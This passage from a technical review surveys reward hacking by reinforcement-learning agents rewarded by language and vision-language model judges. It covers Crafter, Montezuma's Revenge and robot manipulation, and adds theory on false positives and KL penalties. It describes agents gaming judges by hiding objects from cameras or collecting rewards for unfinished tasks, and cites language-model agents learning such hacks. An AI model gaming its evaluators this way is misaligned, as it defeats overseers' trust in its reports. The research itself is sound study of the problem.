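Networks that take account of word order do better, but they can still give similar vectors to sentences that differ in one crucial word. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". They call this problem state entanglement, meaning that the similarity score reflects shared words more than the state the agent ends up in. They distinguish it from composition insensitivity, where the score stays high although the agent has done only part of a task or done the parts in the wrong order. For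 example, an agent that only picks up a tool can earn much of the reward for picking it up and then fixing a machine.

### Captions in Crafter

The best-known method that compares goals with captions is ELLM, which Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. They tested it mainly in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. At each step, a language model receives a description of what the agent can see and suggests goals. The agent acts, a program writes a caption of the result, and the agent earns a reward if the caption is close enough to one of the goals. Each goal can earn a reward at most once per episode. Du and colleagues found that the method depended on this limit, so ELLM, like the other two text-based rewards, needed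 some protection against repetition.

A reward like this can fail because the suggested goals are poor, even if the captions are accurate. Du and colleagues sorted both the goals that the language model suggested and those that led to rewards.

| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% |
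| Wrong for the situation | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

The last two kinds almost disappear from the rewards because the agent can rarely or never achieve them. From that effect alone, goals against common sense would make up about 20% of the rewards, but they make up nearly a third. The agent therefore earned rewards for these goals about twice as often as their share of the suggestions would predict, perhaps because pointless actions are easier to perform than useful ones.

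Even so, by the end of training the agents unlocked about six of Crafter's achievements per episode, compared with nine for agents given ideal goals and exact rewards, and fewer than three for agents rewarded only for novelty. A third of the rewards went to goals that made little sense, but the agents still explored usefully.

The simulator generated the captions in these runs from exact information about what had happened. To test the effect of captioning errors, Du and colleagues instead used captions from a network trained on 847 human captions and 900 synthetic ones. The network rarely missed a real achievement, but it had a rather high false-positive rate. Its caption could resemble a suggested goal closely enough to earn the agent a reward for an achievement it hadn't unlocked.

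Performance dropped but remained relatively good over three training runs, and Du and colleagues describe the method as robust overall. It probably helped that the system captioned only successful actions, so the simulator still filtered out failed attempts, and that the once-per-episode limit stopped the agent from collecting the same false reward repeatedly. A robot with only a camera would not have the simulator's filter. The reward had many false positives, but the experiment doesn't show the agent learning to seek them out.

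### Testing the similarity score directly

Huang and colleagues examined similarity rewards in more detail. They used CLIP to compare an instruction directly with images from the game rather than with a written caption, but the calculation is otherwise much the same. Their tests used a version of Crafter with instructions for mining a diamond, the platform game *Montezuma's Revenge* with 97 handwritten instructions, and a task in the simple grid world Minigrid where the agent has to touch several objects in the right order. They had one judge that used the latest frame and another, based on ELLM, that used a series of frames.

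They first adapted CLIP to each game using recordings of expert play, including deliberately mismatched examples that it should learn to reject. Then they tested the judges by playing recordings in reverse, putting "do not" in front of an instruction, swapping the order of two tasks, or showing the first of two tasks without the second. In each case, the agent's behaviour no longer satisfied the instruction, but the scores stayed high.

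An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown how serious this was. In Crafter, about 98% of the matches that the judges accepted in the test recordings were correct. But agents trained with these judges scored 9.4 and 10.8 on a measure of success across the game's subtasks, while agents with no judge scored 16.8. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difference between expert recordings and the behavior of a learning agent, which constantly gets into situations that no expert would.

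Crafter isn't a clean test of this explanation, however, because the instructions were poor advice for a survival game. They didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks, for example, and the researchers acknowledge that following a fixed list held the agents back. But the judges also lowered scores in the other two games, slightly in *Montezuma's Revenge* and more in Minigrid.

Huang and colleagues mapped where agents received rewards while training in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent's first task is to fetch a key and leave the room, but it earned rewards across large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs. They call this reward hacking, and report that agents tended to settle on easy actions that earned rewards, such as moving in a particular direction, instead of learning the well-timed jumps they needed.

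The map proves that agents reached the false positives. It is weaker evidence that they learned to fall, because untrained agents also fall off cliffs frequently. Stronger evidence would be an increase in falls during training.

### Which kind of error does more harm?

Real judges sometimes withhold rewards that agents have earned and sometimes give rewards that they haven't. In Minigrid, the judges often failed to reward agents that had done what the instruction asked. To measure the effect of each error separately, Huang and colleagues built artificial judges that had access to the agent's exact location. One failed to give rewards at a chosen percentage of the places that should have earned them. Another rewarded all the right places, but also gave a small, one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false positives lowered the agents' final scores more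 than the missed rewards did.

The comparison is slightly biased against false positives. A game has only a few places that should earn a reward and many that shouldn't, so the same error rate produces far more false positives than false negatives. But a real judge faces the same imbalance, which is partly why a low false-positive rate can still do considerable damage.

Experiments with a second set of artificial judges provide better evidence of what agents learn. The agents had to leave rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* through a particular door. Some also received an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Learning speed summarizes reward over the course of training, and higher values are better.

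| Artificial judge | Exploration bonus | Reached the goal | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | – |
| Perfect | No | 100% | 0.287 |
| None | Yes | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect | Yes | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also rewards being near a target | Yes | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Ignores the order of instructions | Yes | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The last judge produced a clear case of exploitation. The final instruction was to walk left to the door, which the agent could not open without a key. Because the judge would reward any instruction at any time, the agent kept pursuing the reward for this one without first fetching the key. It usually stayed stuck even with the exploration bonus. The researchers had planted the judge's error, and a map of the agent's movements showed the agent adapting to it. The judge that rewarded near misses also led agents to fall off cliffs and visit other dead ends more often,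 because a falling agent could pass close enough to a target to be rewarded. Neither judge was a language model, so these runs show what such errors can do, and the tampering tests show that real judges make similar ones.

Huang and colleagues treat having no judge as the extreme case of false negatives, since every success goes unrewarded. On that reading, the table shows that for agents with an exploration bonus, which gives them another way to learn, missing every reward does less harm than giving some false ones. Without the bonus, the agent never reached the goal with no judge, and a perfect judge raised its success rate to 100%.

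They also offer a theoretical argument, based on earlier work by Cheng and colleagues. They treat the judge's reward as an estimate of how promising a situation is, and show that the resulting loss is at most the sum of two quantities. The first measures how far the estimates are too low along the route the best possible agent would take. The second measures how far they are too high along the route the actual agent takes. The best route is fixed, but the agent's own route changes during training and can drift towards whatever the judge overrates, so the second quantity can reinforce itself. This is a helpful way to think about the difference, but it compares upper limits on the loss, so it can't prove that false positives always do more harm in practice.

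ELLM provides some contrary evidence. In Crafter, its language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone. Du and colleagues warn that omissions like this can permanently prevent an agent from learning an important skill. They also tested ELLM in Housekeep, a simulated house where a robot puts misplaced objects where they belong. There the language model decided which placements to reward.

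| Housekeep task | Correct placements rejected | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 12.4% |

The agents were much more successful on the first two tasks. Task 3 had the lowest false-positive rate, but the model rejected half of the correct placements. Four tasks that also differ in other ways are not conclusive evidence, but they suggest that a designer who cares only about false positives could end up with a reward from which agents learn very little.

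### A more cautious similarity reward

Huang and colleagues designed a replacement reward, BiMI, to reduce false positives, even if that meant more false negatives. Under the older scheme, the agent could collect small rewards for an instruction until they reached a cap, and the system then moved on to the next instruction. A series of partial matches could therefore earn the full reward and mark the instruction as complete.

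BiMI pays once for each instruction, and only when the similarity passes a high threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 90% of correct examples would pass. They then subtract the frequency with which the judge had accepted that instruction during the previous round of training:

reward = max(accepted − frequency, 0),

where *accepted* is 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. If the judge had found that the agent was "climbing the ladder" at 5% of all steps, a new match earns 0.95. If it had found this at 60% of steps, it was probably seeing ladders everywhere, and a new match earns only 0.4.

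The table gives the scores for the three games, where higher is better. Each game uses a different scale, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Added reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
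| BiMI, latest frame | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI, several frames | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| BiMI, latest frame, with bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| BiMI, several frames, with bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Compared with the original similarity rewards, BiMI helped a lot in Minigrid and slightly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* also received very little reward for falling off cliffs, so the change seems to have removed the errors it targeted. Huang and colleagues report average improvements of 67% for the judge that saw one frame and 22% for the one that saw several.

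Those averages use the faulty judges as the baseline. The results are less impressive when compared with agents that have no judge. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, BiMI combined with the exploration bonus beat the bonus alone by more than 50%, although the agents still couldn't complete the game. In Minigrid the two were about equal. In Crafter every agent with a judge did worse than an agent with no added reward.

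BiMI's frequency correction caused part of the problem in Crafter. A player has to drink water repeatedly to survive, but BiMI reduced the reward for drinking because it happened so often. When the researchers kept the one-off reward but removed the frequency correction, the Crafter scores rose to 10.7 and 11.1, slightly better than with the original similarity rewards. NetHack's discount for repeated messages has the same weakness in principle. It makes walking into walls unrewarding, but it also cuts the reward for killing a second newt to an eighth of the reward for the first.

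## Training runs with hidden ground truth: robots rewarded by vision-language models

The game agents had some protection against mistaken rewards from a language model. NetHack gave its own task reward, and the captioning program in Crafter described only actions that had worked. A real robot may have only a camera, so robotics researchers often train agents on a vision-language model's reward alone. The simulator, or a person measuring the real scene, keeps a record of which attempts succeeded, hidden from the agent.

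### Perceived and true success

Schroeder and colleagues compare perceived success with true success by plotting a point for each task. The horizontal axis shows the highest progress the judge reported during an attempt, and the vertical axis shows the highest true reward the agent reached during an attempt, both averaged over the finished policy's attempts. Tasks the agent learned appear at the top right, reward hacking at the bottom right, and failures to learn at the bottom left.

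Perceived success takes the highest score in each attempt, so occasional errors by the judge can inflate it. If a judge wrongly reports completion on 5% of frames, at random, the probability that it does so at least once in a 20-frame attempt is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Even an agent that had learned nothing would then appear well towards the right of the plot. The plot shows only finished policies, so a point at the bottom right proves that the judge was wrong, but not that training made it wrong more often. The agents' behaviour, or changes in the judge's reward during training, can help show whether it did.

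### Forty tasks learned from scratch

Schroeder and colleagues used the plot to test SOLE-R1, a judge they had built to estimate progress, on 40 manipulation tasks. Six used a real robot arm and the rest ran in four simulators. The tasks included opening drawers, pressing buttons, picking up cans and sliding a puck into a net. Each agent started with random movements. It saw two camera views and the position of its own arm, had no demonstrations to imitate, and received rewards only from the judge.

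Agents reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge, compared with 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. Schroeder and colleagues also tried specialised reward models, which are networks trained on robot videos to give a score without writing out any reasoning. Agents trained with these models had almost no success outside one simulator, Meta-World, where three of the models led to success rates above 40% on four tasks.

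The 50% threshold is fairly lenient because an attempt counted as a success if the robot met the condition at any moment. Briefly lifting a can and then dropping it was enough. The simulated results average three training runs per task. Each real task had one run, usually with 10 test attempts, so a 50% success rate on a real task can mean five successful attempts by one trained policy.

The researchers were also testing their own system against its rivals, though they tried to help the rivals by comparing several ways of prompting GPT-5 and Gemini on 10 simple tasks and keeping the best. The models did better when given one external camera view at two moments in time than when given extra views or a longer history. When given the external and wrist views together, they sometimes wrongly described several robots.

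Some differences between the judges remained. SOLE-R1 received images from both cameras and the starting frame. On the real robot it scored all 20 frames of an attempt, while GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro scored 10 because they were much slower. Gemini's prompt included a warning that the previous estimate might be wrong and a request for caution; GPT-5's included neither. SOLE-R1's training data also included about 500,000 reasoning examples from LIBERO, one of the four test simulators. Schroeder and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the training on progress estimates, but SOLE-R1 may still have seen LIBERO's scenes in training. These differences make the size of the gap between 24 and 7 hard to interpret, though they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

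### What the judges got wrong

GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mainly at the bottom right of the plot, where agents reliably got high progress estimates while true success stayed near zero. Most of SOLE-R1's failures were at the bottom left. Agents trained with it hovered near an object, tapped a handle repeatedly or kept regrasping it, and SOLE-R1 kept giving them low scores.

Schroeder and colleagues then reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to one main kind of error.

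| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not resolve an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for closeness or alignment | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

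The errors in the first row are the most useful to an agent. A judge might mistake an object hidden behind the gripper for one it has lifted, or a gripper close to a handle for one that is holding it. The agent needs only to find that arrangement and repeat it. Schroeder and colleagues write that agents learned to position "the camera or objects" to trigger such mistakes. For GPT-5 and Gemini, moving the camera can't be the usual explanation, because those judges saw only the external view and not the view from the robot's wrist camera, though an arm can still block an external camera.

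With the next two errors, the agent usually gets less reward than it has earned. A button press can happen between two frames, and a switch may look nearly the same before and after it is flipped. When the view doesn't show clearly whether the gripper is holding an object, SOLE-R1 tends to give a low score. This caution makes SOLE-R1 harder to exploit, but the agent then isn't rewarded for near misses it needed to learn from.

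All four judges gave credit for closeness or alignment in a similar share of their errors. SOLE-R1's mistaken scores usually rose no higher than a moderate level, while the other judges could score the task as complete.

Schroeder and colleagues reward the agent at every step for its estimated progress, rather than for the change since the previous step, so moderate scores can add up. Ignoring the clipping of extreme scores, an arm that hovers for 20 steps at an estimated 60% receives as much total reward as one that receives nothing for 8 steps and then holds a completed state for 12. The researchers also tried a reward based on changes in progress, but found the simpler version sufficient.

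The percentages in the table are shares of each judge's errors, so they don't show how often each judge was wrong. It is unclear whether the researchers reviewed 100 attempts for each judge or 100 in total, and they don't mention a second reviewer. The table supports the plot's broad division between the judges, but its small differences mean little.

### Showing the judge failed attempts

Most recorded robot data shows tasks done correctly, as do the expert game recordings that Huang and colleagues used. When a judge is trained on this robot data, most of its examples of a gripper near a handle come from videos where the gripper then pulls the handle.

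Schroeder and colleagues took successful attempts in a simulator and inserted random actions partway through, to cover the failures that a learning agent produces. Some of the altered attempts failed, and in others the arm recovered and rejoined its original route. The researchers used the simulated distances between gripper, object and goal to label progress exactly at each moment. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, they divided the failures about equally among seven stages, from never approaching the object to failing at the final placement. They couldn't rerun real videos with different actions, so they reversed short segments, which made objects appear to move away from their goals.

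They tested the value of the failed attempts by training another version of the judge without them but with the reversed segments. When agents trained on its rewards, reward hacking increased substantially. The agents hovered near objects, lined up with them without grasping, or hid the failure from the camera, and the judge gave them inflated scores. The exploitation was typically less extreme than with GPT-5 and Gemini.

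This is stronger evidence than the comparison between SOLE-R1 and its rivals, because the researchers kept the underlying model, the computing budget and the agents' learning algorithm the same. It also partly addresses the concern about taking the highest score in each attempt, since both versions were measured the same way.

Reward hacking also increased in a version of the judge without the general training in spatial relations and changes over time. In another version, without the written reasoning, the rewards became flatter and noisier, and agents more often failed to learn at all. So the reasoning seems to have helped agents learn, while the failed attempts and the broader training seem to have made the judge harder to exploit. The paper shows these results as plots rather than counts. Schroeder and colleagues warn that agents can still exploit SOLE-R1 in unfamiliar situations.

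*RoboReward*, from a different research group, supports the case for training on failures. The researchers created failures from existing videos. They changed the instruction for a successful video, so that a clip of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short before the robot finished. Then they measured the average error of a small judge on a scale from 1 to 5.

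| Training data | Error on all robots | Error on the robot with real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without either kind of created failure | 1.450 | 0.797 |

All three versions were trained on real failures from one type of robot and were about equally accurate on that robot. Without the created failures, the judge did much worse on other robots, so real failures from one type of robot evidently didn't teach it to recognize failure in general. These tests measured accuracy on stored videos, so they can't show whether an agent would have found the remaining errors.

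### The nut that never reached the peg

Demo2Reward, the method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, changes the judge's instructions without changing its network. The researchers motivate it with the simulated nut-assembly task. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model, judged at every step whether the nut was on the peg. Over five training runs, the judge's reward rose but the robot never succeeded, although it had started from a policy that imitated successful demonstrations.

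The judge's error rates help explain this. The researchers cut their demonstrations into clips ending at different moments and asked the judge about each one. It accepted 5.3% of the clips that showed an unfinished task, but only 0.6% of those that showed a finished one. Youden's *J* was therefore about −0.05, so finishing the task would on average have lowered the robot's reward.

The judge's reward rose while the robot kept failing, which a negative *J* alone would not cause. The robot's failures must have shifted towards the kind that the judge accepted. This rise is a clearer sign of exploitation than a single point on a plot of finished policies, because it shows a change during training.

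Demo2Reward tries to repair the judge before training starts. A second vision-language model sees a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the judge's mistakes, and it proposes a new instruction. The system keeps the new instruction if it improves

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

The small weight makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognising successes. It also lets an instruction that leads the judge to reject everything get a nearly perfect score. To avoid choosing such an instruction, the researchers ran the search 10 times for each task and kept the best result.

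| Task | Successes accepted, before and after | Failures accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100%, 68.8% | 26.1%, 0% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 33.3%, 6.7% | 1.4%, 0% |
| Nut assembly | 0.6%, 14.9% | 5.3%, 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0%, 41.3% | 0%, 0% |

In the main experiments, the judge scored each attempt once, at the end. Robots did better with the new instructions on the can and square-nut tasks, even though *J* had fallen from 0.74 to 0.69 for the can and from 0.32 to 0.07 for the square nut. If the judge's errors had been random, that fall should have slowed learning. The improvement fits the view that false positives do more harm than missed successes, particularly when success is rare, for reasons explained in the next section. But the false-positive rates come from clips of unfinished demonstrations. An untrained or exploring robot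 makes mistakes that no demonstrator would, so a rate of zero on those clips doesn't guarantee a rate of zero in training.

In the stick task, the new instruction helped by giving the robot a signal to learn from, not by preventing exploitation. The original judge had rejected every clip, successful or not, so a robot had little or nothing to exploit or learn from.

Some of the new instructions are strange. The one for the stick task describes a blue stick as red, and an alternative instruction for closing a box requires the box to be visibly lifted off the table. The researchers suggest that such descriptions match how the judge perceives the scene. Agents trained with different instructions for the same task reached similar success rates. But these instructions mostly describe what distinguishes the end of a few demonstrations from the middle, and the researchers warn that they could stop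 working if the view changed between the demonstrations and training.

Across four Meta-World tasks, the new instructions raised success by up to 40%. They also helped a real robot put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate, averaged over three runs, was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about equal to that of a robot trained on the ground truth. This ground truth was itself something of a proxy, because it measured whether the robot's hand was within a few centimetres of a target, not whether the lid was on the pot.

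### Accuracy on stored videos and success in training

*RoboReward* also used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to reward a real robot. This is the judge that gave full marks when the toy monkey was hanging above its towel. The robot started with a policy trained on many tasks and received one score at the end of each attempt. The researchers compared it with robots rewarded by a person or by RoboReward 8B, a judge they had trained themselves.

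| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so with the first judge, successes on the monkey task rose from one to two. The comparison doesn't show whether the robot learned to dangle the monkey for full marks, because it gives true success without the judge's scores during training. A robot that had exploited the judge and a robot that had learned nothing could both end up at 10%.

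The researchers also compared 22 judges' scores for stored videos with the correct scores. RoboReward 8B had the smallest average error, 0.665 points, compared with 0.811 for GPT-5 and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In three simulated tasks, judges with smaller errors tended to produce more successful agents, with a correlation of 0.83.

A judge's average error doesn't show whether some failures receive full marks. A judge that scores half of all failures one point too high has an average error of 0.5 on failures. So does a judge that gives one failure in eight a 5 instead of a 1 and scores the rest correctly. An agent can get full marks from the second judge if it finds one of the failures that the judge scores as a 5.

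The ranking also depended on how the agents trained. RoboReward's judge was the best on stored videos, but in the 40-task experiment it was among the specialised models that produced almost no success outside Meta-World, while agents rewarded by GPT-5 learned seven tasks. In the Demo2Reward experiments, it didn't lead to a useful policy in Meta-World either. The researchers tried scaling its scores in three ways, but none helped consistently. They suggested that a judge trained on real robots might not transfer well to a simulator. RoboReward scores whole attempts, which probably suits a robot that already succeeds occasionally better than one that starts with random movements.

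### Runs without visible exploitation

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind looked for reward hacking and didn't find it. They trained agents to find, lift or move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. To determine the reward, CLIP compared the current image with the goal and with a fixed set of other goals, and the system converted the similarities into a probability for each goal. If the probability of the right goal passed a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the attempt ended.

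As training continued, the judge's reward and the true reward rose together. The judge's mistakes caused a steady gap between them, but the true reward didn't fall within the training budget. Larger versions of CLIP, up to 1.4 billion parameters, judged stored attempts more accurately and produced better agents.

This is evidence that an imperfect judge can train an agent successfully, but weaker evidence that the agents never exploited the judge. Baumli and colleagues counted reward hacking only if the true reward dropped while the judge's reward kept rising. If an agent learned to do a task properly in most attempts and triggered false positives in others, both rewards could still rise. The drawer-opening arm trained on Robometer behaved in much the same way.

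The steady gap between the judge's reward and the true reward is inconclusive. The published curves show the judge's reward on the training goals but the true reward on goals held back for testing, so some of the gap may come from agents doing worse on unfamiliar goals rather than from false positives.

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a humanoid to hold poses, using CLIP's similarity score as the reward at every step. An attempt counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. The humanoid succeeded in all of its attempts at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of its attempts at putting its hands on its hips, and in none of its attempts at standing on one leg or crossing its arms.

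For each pose, the researchers chose the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. If the agents had been exploiting CLIP, the exploitation should have been worst in these policies. The five perfect results are therefore fairly good evidence against serious exploitation on those poses, at least with that amount of training, even though choosing the best of several runs usually makes a method look better than it is.

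In the two complete failures, the agent could have either exploited the reward or failed to learn. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute the failures they encountered to known weaknesses of vision-language models, such as poor spatial reasoning, which could cause either outcome. Publishing the CLIP reward of the failed policies beside that of a humanoid in the correct pose would help show which occurred.

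### Why the results might differ

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | When the judge gave a reward | Starting policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, GPT-5 or Gemini | Every step, for progress | Random | Most failures had high perceived success |
| Nut assembly, original prompt | Every step, yes or no | Imitated demonstrations | Reward rose, no success |
| Real robot, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Once, from 1 to 5 | Trained on many tasks | Small gain on one task, larger on the other |
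| House and phone, CLIP | Once, ending the attempt | Random | Reward and success rose together |
| Humanoid, CLIP | Every step, for similarity | Untrained | Five of eight poses learned reliably |

Frequent rewards may be one cause of exploitation. If the judge overrates a half-finished state, an agent rewarded at every step can stay there and keep collecting rewards. In the house and phone tasks, the first acceptance ended the attempt, so an agent could collect only one reward per attempt. The Demo2Reward researchers queried their judge at every step in the nut example because this showed reward hacking more clearly, which suggests that they expected a milder effect with one reward per attempt. They don't publish a comparison of the two. Frequent rewards aren't enough on their own to cause exploitation, since the humanoid also received them and learned five poses.

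The kind of task may matter as much. A single image can show that a humanoid is kneeling, and the task only requires it to stay in that position. It can be impossible to see whether a gripper is holding a handle or only touching it. But the house tasks included lifting and moving objects, and the agents improved on those tasks without a visible collapse.

The judge's general ability doesn't explain the pattern either. CLIP is much older and more limited than GPT-5, yet the clearest exploitation happened with GPT-5 and Gemini. Baumli and colleagues asked CLIP which of several known goals the image matched best, an easier question that could have removed some false positives. Their agents also trained on many goals at once, so a trick that worked for only one goal would have earned a small part of the total reward. Or the agents may have needed more training to find an exploit. None of these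 experiments isolates any one of these factors, so the explanation remains open.

Newer judges may also make some of these results obsolete. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro are no longer their makers' newest models, and a model that detects contact and depth more accurately should be harder to mislead in the ways that Schroeder and colleagues describe. Larger versions of CLIP were better judges in both 2023 studies. But the Demo2Reward researchers gained little or nothing by replacing their 8-billion-parameter judge with a 32-billion-parameter one, and SOLE-R1, also an 8-billion-parameter model, outperformed GPT-5 after training on failed attempts. So a higher score on a general vision test would not be enough to show that a newer model is safe to use as a reward. Researchers would have to train agents with the model as the reward and keep the ground truth hidden, preferably with more than three runs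 per task and more than a handful of real robots.

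## Theory: why training finds a judge's errors

At the start of training most attempts fail, so even an accurate judge can give most of its rewards to failures. Suppose that 1% of an agent's attempts succeed, and that the judge accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge accepts 95 of the 100 successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures, so only 95 of the 590 attempts it rewards, or 16%, are successes.

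In general, if a share *s* of attempts succeed and the judge accepts a share *t* of successes and *f* of failures, then

real share of rewards = ts / (ts + f(1 − s)).

With these error rates, the agent must succeed in 5% of its attempts before real successes make up half of its rewards. A stricter judge that accepted 50% of successes and 0.5% of failures would reach that point at a success rate of 1%, even though its Youden's *J* would be 0.495 instead of 0.90. This is one reason the robots in the Demo2Reward experiments could learn better from instructions that lowered *J*. They lost some rewards they had earned, but a larger share of the remaining rewards was for real successes.

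### The same error rate with different results

Training can still work when real successes make up 16% of the rewarded attempts, depending on which failures the judge accepts. Under a very crude learning rule, the agent's next round of attempts has the same mixture of behaviours as the attempts the judge has just rewarded. Suppose one judge makes random errors and accepts any failure with a probability of 5%. Another makes a systematic error and accepts only those failures in which the gripper hides the object, which are 5% of failures at first. Both accept 95% of successes.

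| Round | Success, random errors | Reward, random errors | Success, systematic error | Reward, systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 16% | 20% | 16% | 99% |
| 2 | 78% | 76% | 15% | 99% |
| 3 | 99% | 94% | 15% | 99% |

The two judges have identical error rates on the agent's early attempts, so a test on those attempts wouldn't distinguish them. When the errors are random, the judge is 19 times as likely to reward a success as a failure, so the ratio of successes to failures grows 19-fold every round. When the error is systematic, all other failures disappear after one round, and the agent hides the object in 84% of its attempts. The judge accepts all of those attempts but only 95% of the real successes, so the share of real successes then slowly declines.

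Real learning algorithms change the policy more gradually, and a neural network generalizes from the attempts it has been rewarded for. With five rewarded exploits for every rewarded success, it may learn the exploit long before it learns the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, describe something similar. They trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play small grid games that gave a visible reward and kept a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Training widened the gap between the two. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before finding the safer one. A program gave the rewards, not a language-model judge, so this is evidence only about the learning process.

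### What a KL penalty allows

Developers who train language models often penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the standard objective, which Wang and colleagues set out in their survey, the policy maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each behaviour's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over what the new policy does. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

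The best policy under this objective has a simple form. If it is already the best, moving a little probability from one behaviour to another can't improve it, so reward − β × log(new probability / starting probability) must be the same for every behaviour. Rearranging gives

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, derive the same form and call it an exponential tilting of the starting policy.

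Suppose that a starting policy succeeds honestly in 50% of its attempts, and the judge gives each of these a score of 0.8. The policy uses an exploit in another 0.05% of attempts, and the judge gives each of these 1.0. The remaining attempts are ordinary failures that score 0. The table shows the best policy for different values of β.

| β | Exploit compared with honest success | True success | Average reward |
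|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1,000 times rarer | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 819 times rarer | 69% | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 135 times rarer | 99% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 18 times rarer | 95% | 0.81 |
| 0.03 | 1.3 times rarer | 56% | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 22 times commoner | 4% | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 485,000 times commoner | about 0% | 1.00 |

Optimizing against this judge works very well down to a β of 0.1, because the agent has many ordinary failures to eliminate and the judge scores those correctly. Once they are gone, the agent can get more reward only by replacing successes with exploits. Each halving of β squares the factor e^(0.2/β) that favours the exploit, so the exploit takes over abruptly.

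Somebody who watched 100 attempts by the starting policy would have about a 5% chance of seeing the exploit even once. Its rarity gives surprisingly little protection, because the exploit catches up with honest success when

β = difference in reward / log(how many times rarer the exploit is).

Here, β would need to fall to 0.029. If the exploit were a million times rarer than success instead of a thousand, it would only need to fall to half that. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

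The formula describes the policy an ideal learner would reach, but a real agent has to try the exploit by chance before a reward can reinforce it. In a run of 5,040 attempts, as in the drawer experiment, a policy that stayed as it started would use this exploit two or three times. An exploit a thousand times rarer would almost certainly never appear, unless training rewarded some behaviour that led towards it. When training has no penalty, β is zero and the best policy does whatever scores highest, however rare that behaviour was at the start.

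A judge may also give an exploit and a real success the same score. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed judge can't tell apart. When the scores are equal, the exponential factors cancel, and the ratio between the two behaviours' probabilities stays at its starting value for every positive β. The NetHack check also gave equal scores, with a reward of 50 for both the real Oracle and a hallucinated one. In such cases, the agent's tendencies and what it happens to find first determine which behaviour it learns.

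### Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be safe no matter how an agent was trained. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies such that one earns more proxy reward and the other earns more true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

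Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both of the others, even though it is worth less. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but gives nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is never worth more than either room the proxy rewards.

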